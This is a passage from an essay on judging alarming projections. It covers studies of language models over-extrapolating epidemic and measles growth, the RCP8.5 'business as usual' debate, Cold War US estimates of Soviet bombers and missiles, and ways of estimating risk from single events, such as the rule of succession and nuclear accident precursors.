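The cleanest test used 50 simulated epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public-health intervention cut transmission. The models were given 60 days of the growth phase as unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. The correlation between model capability and forecast accuracy was −0.62. In a control experiment where the series grew linearly and then dropped suddenly, it was +0.61, or +0.70 when the drop was permanent. More capable models therefore do worse when steep growth comes before a drop, because they recognise the growth and extend it, but a drop alone does not put them at a disadvantage.

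Merrill and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real measles records from US states between 1928 and 1962, before there was a vaccine. They used all 1,339 state seasons with adequate data, not just the dramatic ones. They gave the models twelve weeks of counts, starting from the late-summer low. Two weeks ahead, more capable models forecast better, with a correlation of +0.64 between capability and accuracy. That advantage had gone by eight weeks, and at sixteen weeks the correlation was −0.42, meaning more capable models tended to forecast worse. The sixteen-week result is more fragile than the simulated one. When the researchers left out three models from the developer Mistral, the correlation shrank to −0.20, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models.

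Most of the error came from the 90th percentile forecasts. More capable models raised these to follow the growth but left their 10th percentile forecasts roughly where they were. When the growth trend broke, their 90th percentile forecasts were far above the outcome.

Yes/no questions hide this failure. Suppose a measles season ends with 800 cases a week. Two models each gave a 30 per cent chance of more than 1,000, but one had its 90th percentile at 2,000 and the other at 2 million. If the only question is whether cases will exceed 1,000, both get the same score. Merrill and colleagues also used a score that adds up the penalties over every possible threshold, so the second model is penalised for each threshold between 2,000 and 2 million that it gave a real chance of being exceeded. On questions about simulated strategy games, more capable models did better on yes/no scoring (+0.45) but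 worse at the longest span when the score covered the whole distribution (−0.42). In the measles data, yes/no scores improved with capability at all nine thresholds the researchers tried.

The measles count sixteen weeks ahead should have fallen below a model's 90th percentile 90 per cent of the time, but on average it did so only 21 per cent of the time. Most of the upper limits were too low. Those of the more capable models were somewhat closer to the truth, but their average score was still worse because a few overshot enormously. A planner who used one of these models to prepare for the worst case could therefore get an upper limit that the actual count usually exceeds, or one that is far too high.

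The tests also favoured forecasters who expected a break in the trend. Every simulated epidemic included an intervention, and measles outbreaks subside each year. Merrill and colleagues did not test steep series that kept growing, on which the models that extrapolated more aggressively might have done better. Their results show that capable models extrapolate too far when growth breaks, but not how often this would make their forecasts worse in practice.

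Warnings about the trend had mixed effects. Telling the models that "the current trend may or may not continue" did not help on Covid-19 or hyperinflation data. Naming the country and start date of a Covid-19 series changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. Similar information about hyperinflation had no effect, although the models could give the history when asked. In one case Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model tested, mentioned that a currency reform could stabilise Brazilian prices, but continued with "But following the trend" and gave a median about seven million times too high.

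### "Business as usual" in climate research

RCP8.5 is a climate scenario in which greenhouse gases and other human influences add 8.5 watts of heating per square metre by 2100. Its designers meant it as a high-end case among futures without climate policy, but many later studies called it "business as usual", and readers took it to be the path the world was on. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* in 2020 that it required roughly a fivefold increase in coal use, and that existing policies pointed to about 3 °C of warming. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the scenario the same year, arguing that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1 per cent of RCP8.5 and that it remained useful for planning until mid-century.

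The two sides were partly talking about different periods, since high and moderate emissions scenarios differ little in their first decades. The researchers who design scenarios for the next generation of climate models have since judged emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 to be implausible, citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions. Cheaper renewables and climate policy are at least partly responses to the danger, so it is hard to tell how much RCP8.5 overestimated emissions from the start and how much those responses lowered them.

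### Who could interrupt the trend

A reader of an alarming projection can start by asking who could interrupt the trend. Sometimes nobody can, as with the number of 80-year-olds ten years from now, which depends mainly on people who are already 70. Officials can do little to change that number, so a projection of it is close to a forecast. With Ebola, families, burial teams, health ministries and foreign donors could all intervene, and some had begun to before the projection appeared. In the example of attacks on small firms, the firms, the police and the companies that write the firms' software could act.

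The next step is to compare how fast they could act with the doubling time. With a 20-day doubling time, cases grow 2.8-fold during a 30-day delay, close to the threefold rise in peak cases that Meltzer and colleagues found for a one-month delay. If the minister can have protection in place within two years, attacks that double yearly will reach 160 before it takes effect. The projection of 320 for the third year assumes that she never acts or that the protection fails. A worst case for planning should usually extend the trend until an effective response is likely, with some allowance for a late or weak one.

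The projection should also state what it assumes about the response, preferably beside the number. CDC's January 2015 update did this better than the original. It projected less than three months ahead and added a lower figure, which assumed that patients moved into safer care each month, and an upper figure, which assumed that they moved out of it. The central figures were still too high. They put Sierra Leone at 15,700 cases and Guinea at 5,500 by 20 March, but the two countries recorded 14,124 and 3,811 in the whole epidemic. Frequent revision also helps. Shaman, Yang and Kandula (2014), in *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak*, issued new six-week forecasts every week and had found some evidence of slower growth in Liberia by the end of October.

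If a projection gives one large number and does not mention anyone responding to the threat, the reader should assume it leaves responses out and ask for a second number that includes them.

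## What an adversary could do and what it will probably do

Unlike the spread of a virus, the number of missiles a country builds depends on a decision by its government, which usually keeps that decision secret. An analyst who projects a rival's forces can therefore estimate either its capability (what it could do if it tried) or its intention (what it will probably choose to do). If the Soviet Union goes on to build only four missiles, the forecast that it "could have 500 missiles by 1961" may still be true, but the forecast that it "will probably have 500 missiles by 1961" looks badly wrong.

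The United States has declassified many of its estimates of Soviet forces, and researchers can compare them with what the Soviet Union built. This makes them a good test of judgments about both what an adversary could do and what it will probably do.

### The argument for planning against capabilities

Military doctrine puts capability first. According to CIA's *Notes on Intelligence Estimates*, an intelligence officer should report what the enemy can do, and should say how likely the enemy is to do it only if the information supports that judgement.

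The usual argument for preparing for what a rival could do is that its leaders can hide their intentions and change them overnight, while its forces take years to build and are hard to conceal. A country that waits for proof of hostile intentions may have no time left to arm. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, describes a further belief among American intelligence officers of the early Cold War that an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only mean paying for too much insurance.

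Soviet intentions were hidden from the US intelligence agencies. In 1962 the agencies agreed that the Soviet Union would probably not put long-range missiles in Cuba, but U-2 reconnaissance aircraft then photographed missiles there. Before the Soviet interventions in Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979, the agencies could see troops gathering but could not tell whether Moscow would use them. They had the same difficulty with Poland in 1980 and 1981, when the troops stayed out.

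It is less clear that intentions changed faster than forces. Leaders can reverse a decision to invade in a day, but broader Soviet aims seem to have been fairly steady. Between 1946 and 1952, American estimates of what Soviet forces could do in an attack usually looked one and a half to two years ahead, and the date they looked to kept moving later. But forces could grow quickly. According to official figures that the strategist Wohlstetter quotes in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the Soviet Union went from 340 to 720 operational launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in the year to October 1967.

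The argument has a deeper problem when it concerns the future. An observer can count the bombers on an airfield today, but the number in five years depends on how many the rival decides to build. An analyst who refuses to guess that decision usually has to assume the rival will build as many as it can, which is also an assumption about intention, and an extreme one.

### The bomber gap

Between 1955 and 1957, US intelligence projected that the Soviet Union would have 700 to 800 heavy bombers, the type built to reach the United States. The Soviets never fielded more than 150, plus about 50 fitted out as tankers. A 1954 estimate also projected 850 Soviet tankers by 1959, to refuel medium bombers on their way to America. The Soviet air force had no experience of refuelling in the air at the time, and it acquired about 70 tankers.

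Garthoff blames the overestimate of Soviet bombers on poor information about Soviet aircraft development and mistaken assumptions about what the Soviet military would think it needed. The US Air Force supplied the projections, and the other agencies, including CIA, at first accepted them. Garthoff's account does not include the popular story that analysts saw many bombers at one airbase and assumed that every other base held as many. The dates also fit that story badly, since the projections began in 1955 and the U-2 did not fly over the Soviet Union until July 1956. Its photographs of aircraft factories then helped CIA lower the estimate.

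The same agencies made the opposite mistake about medium bombers. They expected the Soviet fleet to level off at about 700 by 1958, but by 1960 it was more than twice as large. American planners cared most about weapons that could cross an ocean. Soviet planners also had to worry about American and allied forces near their borders, and they built many shorter-range weapons to attack those forces. Both the earlier overestimate and this underestimate came from assuming that a rival shares one's own preferences, a habit that The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) calls "mirror-imaging."

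### The missile gap

In March 1957, US intelligence agencies expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM that August and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. By December the agencies had brought the date forward to between mid-1958 and mid-1959.

According to the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), the agencies knew of four launches from a new Soviet test range, two of which had put satellites into orbit, and had followed hundreds of tests of shorter-range missiles. From this they concluded that the Soviet Union would probably have up to 10 prototype ICBMs at first, and could have 100 about a year later and 500 two or at most three years after the first ones. On that timetable the 500th missile would be ready between mid-1960 and mid-1962, but in 1961 the Soviet Union had four ICBMs.

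The estimate "arbitrarily defined" 500 missiles as a substantial capability, without basing the figure on evidence about Soviet plans, and then worked out how soon the Soviet Union could have that many. It found that missiles "could probably be produced" at the necessary rate, with launch sites and trained crews to match. "Probably" applied to what Soviet factories and crews could achieve, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean that the missiles would probably exist. If, for example, there was a 70 per cent chance that the Soviet Union could build 500 in time, and a 10 per cent chance that it would choose to if it could, the chance of 500 missiles was 7 per cent.

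The December 1957 estimate gives 100 and 500 missiles as points on a single timetable, and the head of Air Force intelligence concurred with the estimate. Historians sometimes describe this episode as a disagreement between two agencies, though. For example, the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* gives the CIA's late-1957 figure for 1960 as 100 missiles and the Air Force's as 500.

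The agencies did disagree later, when Soviet ICBM tests stopped for a long period in 1958 and 1959. CIA, the Army and the Navy thought the missile had technical problems. The Air Force thought testing had gone well and the Soviet Union was already deploying the missile. Each side could fit the pause to what it already believed. Satellite photographs settled the dispute in 1961 by showing that the Soviet Union had deployed only a handful of its bulky first ICBMs. Its leaders were waiting for a better missile.

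### From possible to probable numbers

In January 1960, the US defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told a congressional committee that the new figures described what the Soviet Union would probably do, whereas earlier ones had described what it could theoretically do. The CIA now expected 36 Soviet ICBMs by the end of 1960 and 100 by mid-1961, assuming an "orderly" rate of production. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* likewise described missile development as orderly rather than a "crash" programme.

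The Soviet Union had deployed two by the end of the year. The new method brought the estimate much closer to the truth, but 36 was still eighteen times the actual number, because the agencies had little more evidence about Soviet plans than before.

Joseph Alsop, the columnist who coined the phrase "missile gap", thought the change was reckless. In a reply published with Wohlstetter's *Rivals, But No "Race"*, he recalled that in October 1960 about 70 per cent of the intelligence community was optimistic, while 30 per cent still feared a gap. He argued that doing nothing was like playing Russian roulette with three of ten chambers loaded. He was right that the optimists had weak evidence, because the U-2 had photographed only part of the Soviet Union and there could have been missiles elsewhere. But the share of analysts who feared a gap was not the probability of one, and a Soviet lead in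 missiles would not have made an attack certain. A president in 1960 needed the agencies' own estimate of the probability of a large Soviet force, as well as the most likely number of missiles.

Within a few years the estimates had become too low. Garthoff reports these national estimates of operational Soviet ICBM launchers:

| Estimate made | Forecast for | Estimate | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
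| August 1960 | mid-1963 | up to 700 | about 200 |
| June 1961 | mid-1964 | up to 400 | about 200 |
| October 1963 | 1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
| October 1964 | mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | mid-1975 | 500–1,000 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

The estimators of the mid-1960s assumed that the Soviet Union wanted "a satisfactory deterrent" and thought that several hundred missiles would provide one. The Soviet leaders evidently wanted more. A forecast of what a rival will probably do can thus be as wrong as a forecast of what it could do, and this one made the more dangerous error of predicting too few missiles.

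### Wohlstetter's 51 predictions

By 1974, many critics of American defence policy believed that the Pentagon regularly exaggerated Soviet forces and then built weapons to match the exaggeration. Wohlstetter tested this belief against the annual statements in which the secretary of defence presented his programme to Congress. He chose them over intelligence estimates because they gave precise numbers and officials used them to justify spending. The secretary had also said that the top of his range was higher than the highest figure in the national estimates, so any exaggeration should have shown up in his statements.

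Wohlstetter collected every long-range prediction from 1962 to 1971 that he could check by mid-1972. He left out short-range ones that mostly counted launchers already under construction. That gave him 51 predictions, each with a low and a high figure, and he took the halfway point as the mid-range.

| Soviet weapon | Predictions | Mid-range too high | High figure too high | Average ratio of mid-range to actual |
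|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 3 | 0.74 |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0.77 |
| Total | 51 | 2 | 9 | – |

The low figure was never too high. Even the high figure for ICBMs averaged only 0.80 of the actual number.

These ratios make the predictions look better than they were, because each total included missiles that the Soviet Union had already built or started. Suppose 800 launchers exist or are under construction, and an official predicts a total of 1,000, but the total reaches 1,400. The prediction is 71 per cent of the actual total, but it includes only 200 of the 600 new launchers, or a third. When Wohlstetter made this correction for ICBMs, the average mid-range prediction fell from 0.67 of the actual total to 0.33 of the actual increase.

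If the predictions had been unbiased, the mid-range would have been too high about half the time, or in some 25 cases instead of two. But the 51 cases are not independent, because officials predicted the same forces year after year. One surprise, such as the rapid growth in ICBMs after 1965, could therefore make many predictions wrong. The count is good evidence of a large bias in that decade but weaker evidence of a lasting one.

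Wohlstetter offered two explanations. Officials overcorrected after the embarrassment of the missile gap, and they assumed that Soviet leaders shared an American theory that a country needs only enough missiles to destroy some of its enemy's cities. In 1965 Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, said there was no sign that the Soviet Union wanted a strategic force as large as America's.

### What the count leaves out

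Wohlstetter's period begins just after the missile gap, an error he discusses separately and treats as a brief exception. But a count that started in 1957 would have included some of the largest overestimates on record. The period ends in 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles.

He counted only bombers and missile launchers. Of the 51 predictions, 25 concerned bombers, and the main error in those was expecting the Soviet Union to retire old aircraft sooner than it did. That error is less alarming than missing a build-up of new missiles.

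Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, who replied to the article, objected that a missile's danger also depends on its accuracy and on how many warheads it carries. The United States had expected the Soviet Union to deploy missiles with several separately aimed warheads (MIRVs) earlier than it did. Halperin and Stone also cited McNamara's statement in 1967 that China might test a space or long-range missile before the end of that year. They dated the first test to 1973, but the delay does not refute McNamara, who said only that a test might happen. They added that classified estimates were only part of the public debate. Officials could make a threat look larger by releasing only the more worrying parts.

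Estimates of Soviet missile defences were far too high. Paul Nitze, a former senior defence official, recalled a forecast of about 2,000 long-range interceptors and another 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. The Soviet Union had deployed fewer than 100. The forecast was one reason the United States put multiple warheads on its own missiles. In Nitze's account, the Soviet Union then abandoned its short-range defences because they could not stop so many warheads. If he is right, the American response caused part of the gap between forecast and outcome, as the response to the Ebola epidemic did in that case, and it would be wrong to count the whole gap as forecasting error.

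Halperin and Stone also complained that nobody believed in "invariable" overestimation. Wohlstetter probably did overstate his opponents' view, but the count still refutes the weaker and common claim that the Pentagon usually exaggerated. He concluded that officials sometimes estimated too high, sometimes too low, and sometimes correctly, without claiming that they underestimated as a rule.

### Team B and the "window of vulnerability"

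The low estimates of the 1960s made people more worried about Soviet missiles in the 1970s. In 1976 the government formed a panel known as Team B to give an alternative reading of the intelligence. Its report emphasized the view that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy American forces in a first strike. Later national estimates stated that the Soviet goal was to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war".

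Many American experts then feared that the early 1980s would be a "window of vulnerability", when a Soviet attack could destroy about 90 per cent of America's land-based ICBMs in their silos. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, checked this fear against Soviet documents, mainly the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who had advised the Communist Party leadership on the defence industry.

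American intelligence knew how many missiles the Soviet Union had but overestimated their accuracy. Engineers measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads land. Before Team B, the agencies put the CEP of the first Soviet MIRVed missiles at about 470 metres, and afterwards they lowered it to about 400. According to Soviet records, it was 650 to 700, so the revision increased the error. For the improved missiles that followed, the American estimate was 220 to 280 metres and the Soviet figure was 350 to 400.

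These differences matter because the chance of destroying a hardened silo depends on the square of the CEP. The standard formula is

chance of destruction by one warhead = 1 − 0.5^((*r*/CEP)²)

where *r* is the distance within which the warhead destroys the silo. Suppose that at a CEP of 250 metres, two warheads together have a 90 per cent chance of destroying a silo, and that none fail to arrive. Each warhead on its own then has a chance of 68 per cent. If the true CEP is 375 metres, this drops to 40 per cent, and the chance for the pair drops to 64 per cent. Out of 1,000 silos, about 360 survive instead of 100. An analyst who gets the CEP wrong by a third can therefore turn a failed attack into an apparently successful one. Podvig calculated that the Soviet force barely reached the estimated capability in 1991, about ten years later than American intelligence had reported.

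The agencies also thought Soviet silos could withstand at least 5,000 pounds per square inch, but the strongest were built for 1,500. In 1981 and 1982 they predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 10,000 ICBM warheads by 1988, assuming it would ignore an arms control treaty. Soviet planners had decided around 1970 to have 6,200 to 6,500 by the early 1980s and then stay at that level. The agencies did not know about this limit and projected that two decades of steady growth would continue.

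Podvig concludes that the Soviet Union mainly wanted to be able to retaliate after an attack. It spent heavily on missiles that could survive a nuclear strike, on mobile launchers and on early warning, and it abandoned a guided warhead that would have greatly improved accuracy. This is persuasive, although missiles that can survive an attack can also be used in a first strike, and much of his evidence comes from one official's papers. The evidence about accuracy is stronger than the evidence about motives because it includes test flight results.

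*Estimating Intentions in an Age of Terrorism* (2005) revisits Garthoff's 1978 list of ten common fallacies in judging Soviet intentions. One was the belief that Soviet capabilities were larger than deterrence required, which could lead people to infer that the extra weapons must be for attack. But a government may build more than an outsider thinks it needs because it fears more enemies or wants to keep its arms factories busy. Podvig found that the industry's momentum explained much of the Soviet build-up. Estimators in the mid-1960s relied on a similar American idea of what was "enough" and underestimated the build-up because they expected the Soviet Union to stop there. In the 1970s, the same standard led to fears of a first strike.

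The record also suggests that overestimates can do more than add a margin of safety. The window of vulnerability helped to justify new American missiles, and estimates of Soviet missile defences helped to justify MIRVs. Garthoff argues that such programmes could in turn influence what the Soviet Union built, a possibility the estimators hardly ever considered. But high estimates do not always lead to more weapons. Wohlstetter points out that McNamara decided against a large missile defence for American cities partly because he expected the Soviet Union to overwhelm it.

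### "Could" after the Cold War

In 1998 a commission chaired by Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, warned that hostile states could soon threaten the United States with ballistic missiles. It judged that North Korea and Iran could do this within about five years of deciding to, and Iraq within about ten. The Arms Control Association's summary gives the five-year figure but omits that it is counted from the decision, much as headlines about Ebola dropped the words "without additional interventions".

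None of the three countries had successfully tested an ICBM by 2003, when an American-led invasion overthrew Iraq's government. North Korea fired a long-range rocket in 2006 that soon failed, and first tested an ICBM successfully in 2017, nineteen years after the report. The commission's five-year estimate for North Korea was far too short if the leadership decided to build an ICBM before 1998, but about right if it decided around 2012. Outsiders do not know when it decided, so they cannot properly judge the estimate.

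The 1999 US national intelligence estimate was more specific, stating that Iran "could test an ICBM" in the second half of the next decade with Russian technology and help. Iran did not test one in that period, but this does not strictly refute the estimate, since "could" is compatible with any outcome. The estimate also included judgements of what was "most likely", but according to the Arms Control Association it gave the more alarming possibilities first.

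A "could" judgement is more informative if it states how hard the country would have to try, what help it would need and how likely both are. The 1999 estimate named the help but gave no probability for it in its leading statement about Iran, so readers had to decide for themselves how much to worry.

### Institutional interest and bluff

The agencies that estimate a threat may benefit if it looks large. The US Air Force, which ran America's heavy bombers and land-based ICBMs, gave the highest figures for Soviet ICBMs throughout the missile gap. In June 1961 it still expected up to 1,450 by mid-1966, a number the Soviet Union reached in 1971. The Army and Navy gave the lowest figures and were closest to the truth. John F. Kennedy preferred the Air Force's numbers while running for president against the governing party. The Arms Control Association notes that the government also hires firms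 to assess foreign weapons that the same firms may win contracts to counter.

Self-interest helps explain why some agencies gave higher figures than others, but it does not explain the whole record. In 1964 the Air Force, which stood to gain from a large threat, again gave a higher estimate than the other agencies, predicting 600 to 900 Soviet ICBMs by 1970. The Soviet Union had 1,371 by then, so the Air Force's estimate was too low by at least a third.

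A rival can also have an interest in being overestimated. After Sputnik, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he exaggerated, he replied that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. For a country that is behind, such a bluff is a cheap substitute for weapons. It works best on analysts who already assume the worst, because they have little reason to question it.

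Khrushchev's claims about his forces were sometimes accurate. In January 1960 he announced that the Soviet armed forces had 3,624,000 members and that he would cut them by a third. The latest American estimate was 4,325,000. The CIA pressed the US military services to justify their figures in detail, which they often could not do, and the agencies then accepted his number as "substantially correct". The agencies had earlier underestimated Soviet forces, which grew to nearly 6 million in 1952 and 1953 while American estimates never went above 4.5 million.

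A rival can also hide what it has, as the Soviet Union did in Cuba. Analysts should therefore ask what the rival would gain from a false impression, but this only helps them decide which statements to doubt. They still need evidence the rival does not control. Satellite photographs settled the missile gap question because Khrushchev could not fake hundreds of launch sites.

### The direction of error

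American estimates of Soviet forces erred in both directions. In the late 1950s they were too high for heavy bombers and ICBMs but too low for medium bombers and medium-range missiles. In the 1960s they were too low for ICBMs and too high for missile defences. By about 1980 they were too high for missile accuracy, silo strength and future warhead numbers.

For any one weapon, though, the errors often ran in the same direction for years, so people are tempted to correct the next estimate by the size of the last mistake. That can make a bad estimate worse. In 1964, an official who remembered the missile gap might have halved the forecast for 1970 from 400 to 700 ICBMs to 200 to 350, when the true number was 1,371. Another official, who had read Wohlstetter, might have raised the 1982 forecast of 10,000 warheads by half, to 15,000, which was more than twice what the Soviet Union planned.

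The assumption behind an estimate helps show whether it is likely to be too high or too low. The forecasts of 1957 were too high because they assumed that the Soviet Union would build missiles as fast as it could. Those of the mid-1960s were too low because they assumed that it would stop when it had what Americans considered enough. An analyst without good evidence of a rival's plans should give the decision-maker an estimate under each assumption about the rival's effort, and say how likely each assumption is.

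## What a single episode shows

Many threat assessments start from a single event, unlike estimates of Soviet missiles, which American analysts could eventually count using satellites. Suppose thieves empty one of a bank's vaults, and the directors ask how worried they should be about the others. The burglary proves that thieves can empty a vault, but it is much weaker evidence about how often they will do so or how much the next gang will take.

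### Existence proof and base rate

An existence proof shows that something can happen by giving a case in which it did. If a bank's directors believed that nobody could break into the vault, one burglary proves them wrong, however many quiet nights came before it. The burglary also shows one way to break in. If the thieves came through the cellar wall next door, other banks with the same kind of wall know what to check, but a bank with no cellar next door has less to learn.

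The base rate is how often an event occurs out of all the times it could have. The directors can't estimate it from the empty vault alone, because they also need to know how many vaults there are and how long those vaults went without a robbery. One burglary a year among 20 vaults is far more alarming than one among 20,000. Similarly, a single new aircraft would have proved that Soviet factories could build heavy bombers, but not how many they would build, which is what the bomber gap estimates got wrong.

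A single event should change people's estimates when the competing estimates are far apart, so it should not be dismissed as an anecdote in such cases. Suppose the directors think it equally likely that thieves empty a vault once in 1,000 vault-years or once in 100,000, and one burglary then occurs within 1,000 vault-years. The chance of exactly one burglary is about 37 per cent at the higher rate and 1 per cent at the lower. The directors should now consider the higher rate about 37 times as likely as the lower one. This calculation requires knowing the number of vault-years in which the burglary occurred.

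### Estimating a rate from one event or none

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a simple estimate for such cases, the rule of succession. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is

(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that an event will occur on the next trial. It assumes that before the first trial, every rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. After one event in 1,000 trials, the estimate is 2/1,002, or about 0.2 per cent. An analyst who knows only about the event, and treats it as the single trial, gets 2/3. People who hear of one disaster and expect another soon are making roughly this calculation, leaving out the occasions when no disaster occurred.

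Laplace's assumption is often too pessimistic about rare disasters. For a new kind of factory with no track record, the rule gives a one-half chance of an accident in the first year. After ten accident-free years, it still gives a chance of 1/12, about 8 per cent, for the next year. An engineer who knows how the factory works may have good reason to start from a much lower figure.

The rule of three needs no starting assumption of this kind. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, the 95 per cent upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. At a rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is close to 3/*n*. A hundred trials without an event therefore give an upper limit of about 3 per cent, and a thousand give about 0.3 per cent. To show with this rule that a rate is below one in a million, an analyst needs about three million trials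 without an event.

A single event leaves a wide range of plausible probabilities, even when the analyst knows the number of trials. If one event occurs in 1,000 independent trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the probability per trial runs from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180, a factor of 220.

### Vivid episodes

These calculations also assume that a trial's outcome did not affect whether the analyst heard about it. In practice, people hear about an episode because it was frightening or unusual. Suppose an industry has 1,000 incidents a year, of which 10 are serious, and newspapers report every serious one but only one in a hundred of the rest. Readers see about 20 incidents, half of them serious, although only 1 per cent of all incidents are.

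Selection also leads analysts to overestimate the severity of the next event, because a milder incident usually follows one that made the news for being extreme. Dull incidents can also be important. If a fault causes no visible damage for years, nobody reports it, and the analyst underestimates how common it is.

Near misses are especially open to interpretation. In *Warning, or False Alarm?*, Sandman explains that safety professionals treat a near miss as a warning because they know that the behaviour involved often ends in an accident. People without that knowledge may conclude that the behaviour is fairly safe, since nothing bad happened. Sandman lists vividness and hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once it is known, among the factors that affect which reading people choose. Both readings depend on the ratio of near misses to accidents, which a single near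 miss does not show.

### Studying one case in depth

Organisations often have to learn from events that are too rare to analyse statistically. In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) describe two ways they do this. An organisation can experience the event more richly, by collecting more detail and considering several interpretations, or it can simulate experience by working through events that almost happened and hypothetical histories (the "or fewer" of the title).

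Commercial aviation needs such methods because accidents have become rare. Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) warns that an industry that learns only from rare events will rarely learn, and recommends treating a unique event as a detailed story instead of a single data point. Suppose a crew lines up with the wrong runway at night and notices just in time. The statistics would include this only as one near miss, but a detailed story would cover the controller's wording, the lighting, the crew's expectations and the moment someone spotted the mistake. Investigators can check each of these on the many flights that end normally.

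The main objection is that a detailed story can be convincing and wrong. Twenty details from one flight are not twenty independent observations, and investigators who know how the flight ended tend to pick out the details that lead there. March and colleagues concede that their methods guarantee neither agreement nor valid knowledge. They also point out that organisations want people to agree on an interpretation as well as get it right, and an airline's staff can all agree on a mistaken explanation.

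An explanation drawn from a single flight is a hypothesis, which investigators can test against uneventful flights. If they blame a crew's mistake on the lighting, but hundreds of crews land safely under the same lights every month, the lighting alone cannot explain the mistake.

### Accident precursors

Nuclear regulators try to calculate how close a near miss came to disaster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program in 1979. A precursor is an event that could have severely damaged a reactor's core if more equipment had failed or staff had made more mistakes. NRC analysts take the failures that occurred as given and use a model of the plant to estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, which the NRC calls the conditional core damage probability. If equipment was out of order but no emergency occurred, the analysts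 calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

In a hypothetical case, a plant loses its outside power supply and depends on two diesel generators. Each fails 5 per cent of the time, and if both fail, there is a 2 per cent chance that the staff cannot restore power in time. The probability of core damage is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 1 in 20,000. If one generator was already broken when the supply failed, the probability is 0.05 × 0.02, or 1 in 1,000. In both cases a generator may start and prevent any damage, but core damage is twenty times as likely when one generator is already broken.

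The NRC counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, although the threshold is higher for some emergencies. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes the selection for 2024. Plants submitted 165 event reports, NRC staff analysed 24 of them, and nine were precursors. Inspectors found a tenth precursor that no plant had reported. In July, one reactor at the South Texas plant lost outside power and shut down automatically, and its emergency generators started. The NRC put the probability of core damage at 4 in a million.

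Most operating problems fall well below the threshold. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, the NRC evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005, and only 262 exceeded 1 in a million. Of these, 166 exceeded 1 in 10,000 and three exceeded 1 in 10, including the fire at the Browns Ferry plant.

Precursors are useful because a lack of accidents is weak evidence of safety. The United States had roughly 95 working reactors in the decade to 2024, and none suffered core damage. The rule of three, applied to those 950 reactor-years, gives an upper limit of about one accident in 317 reactor-years, or as often as every three or four years somewhere in the country. In the same decade the NRC identified 74 precursors that it could analyse. Hunter reports that two of them accounted for about 65 per cent of the combined risk, so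 a simple count would have been a poor measure of the danger.

The main objection is that the probability comes largely from the model rather than from the event itself. NRC (1999) describes the calculation as mapping observed failures onto accident sequences in its risk models, so a sequence that the modellers never thought of adds nothing to the result. The result also depends on estimated inputs. If both generators in the invented case contained the same faulty part, the second might fail half the time instead of 5 per cent of the time, and the probability would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

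Precursors also go out of date. When NRC staff analysed events from 1982 and 1983 more than a decade later, they noted that changes to plants and procedures might have made some of them much less likely, or even impossible. An analyst using these events to estimate today's risk would first have to check which could still happen.

### Downward counterfactuals

Gordon Woo, who studies catastrophe risk, starts from a past event and asks how it could have turned out worse. In *Downward Counterfactuals*, Woo (2025) takes the term from psychology, where it means imagining a worse outcome than the one that occurred. After a flood, for example, an analyst might ask what would have happened if the storm had stayed over the valley for another six hours, or if the river had already been high when the rain began.

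Woo (2019), in *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events*, argues that such questions are needed because records are short. Fifty years of flood records for a region may not include a once-in-500-years flood. Risk analysts already add imagined extremes to their records, but Woo points out that disasters have still surprised them. Working backwards from a real event can expose combinations that nobody had included. *Downward counterfactual analysis of multi-risk cascades* extends the method to disasters that trigger others, where a small change to the original event can push a system past a tipping point.

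The method does not give the worse outcome a probability or limit how far an analyst may alter the event. Staying close to what really happened helps, but people disagree about which changes are small. Analysts using the method also look only for worse outcomes, although a flood that could easily have been worse might just as easily have been milder. A planner who hears only the worse versions will overestimate the danger.

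Climate scientists can partly overcome this because they can rerun their simulations. Finkel and O'Gorman (2025), in *Boosting Ensembles for Statistics of Tails at Conditionally Optimal Advance Split Times*, work on methods that slightly change a simulation before a moderate event so that some reruns produce a severe one. The aim is to estimate how common severe events are without simulating the many years it would take for them to occur. This depends on a simulation that represents the weather well, and nobody has an equally good one for burglars or hostile governments.

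### The attack on Hugging Face

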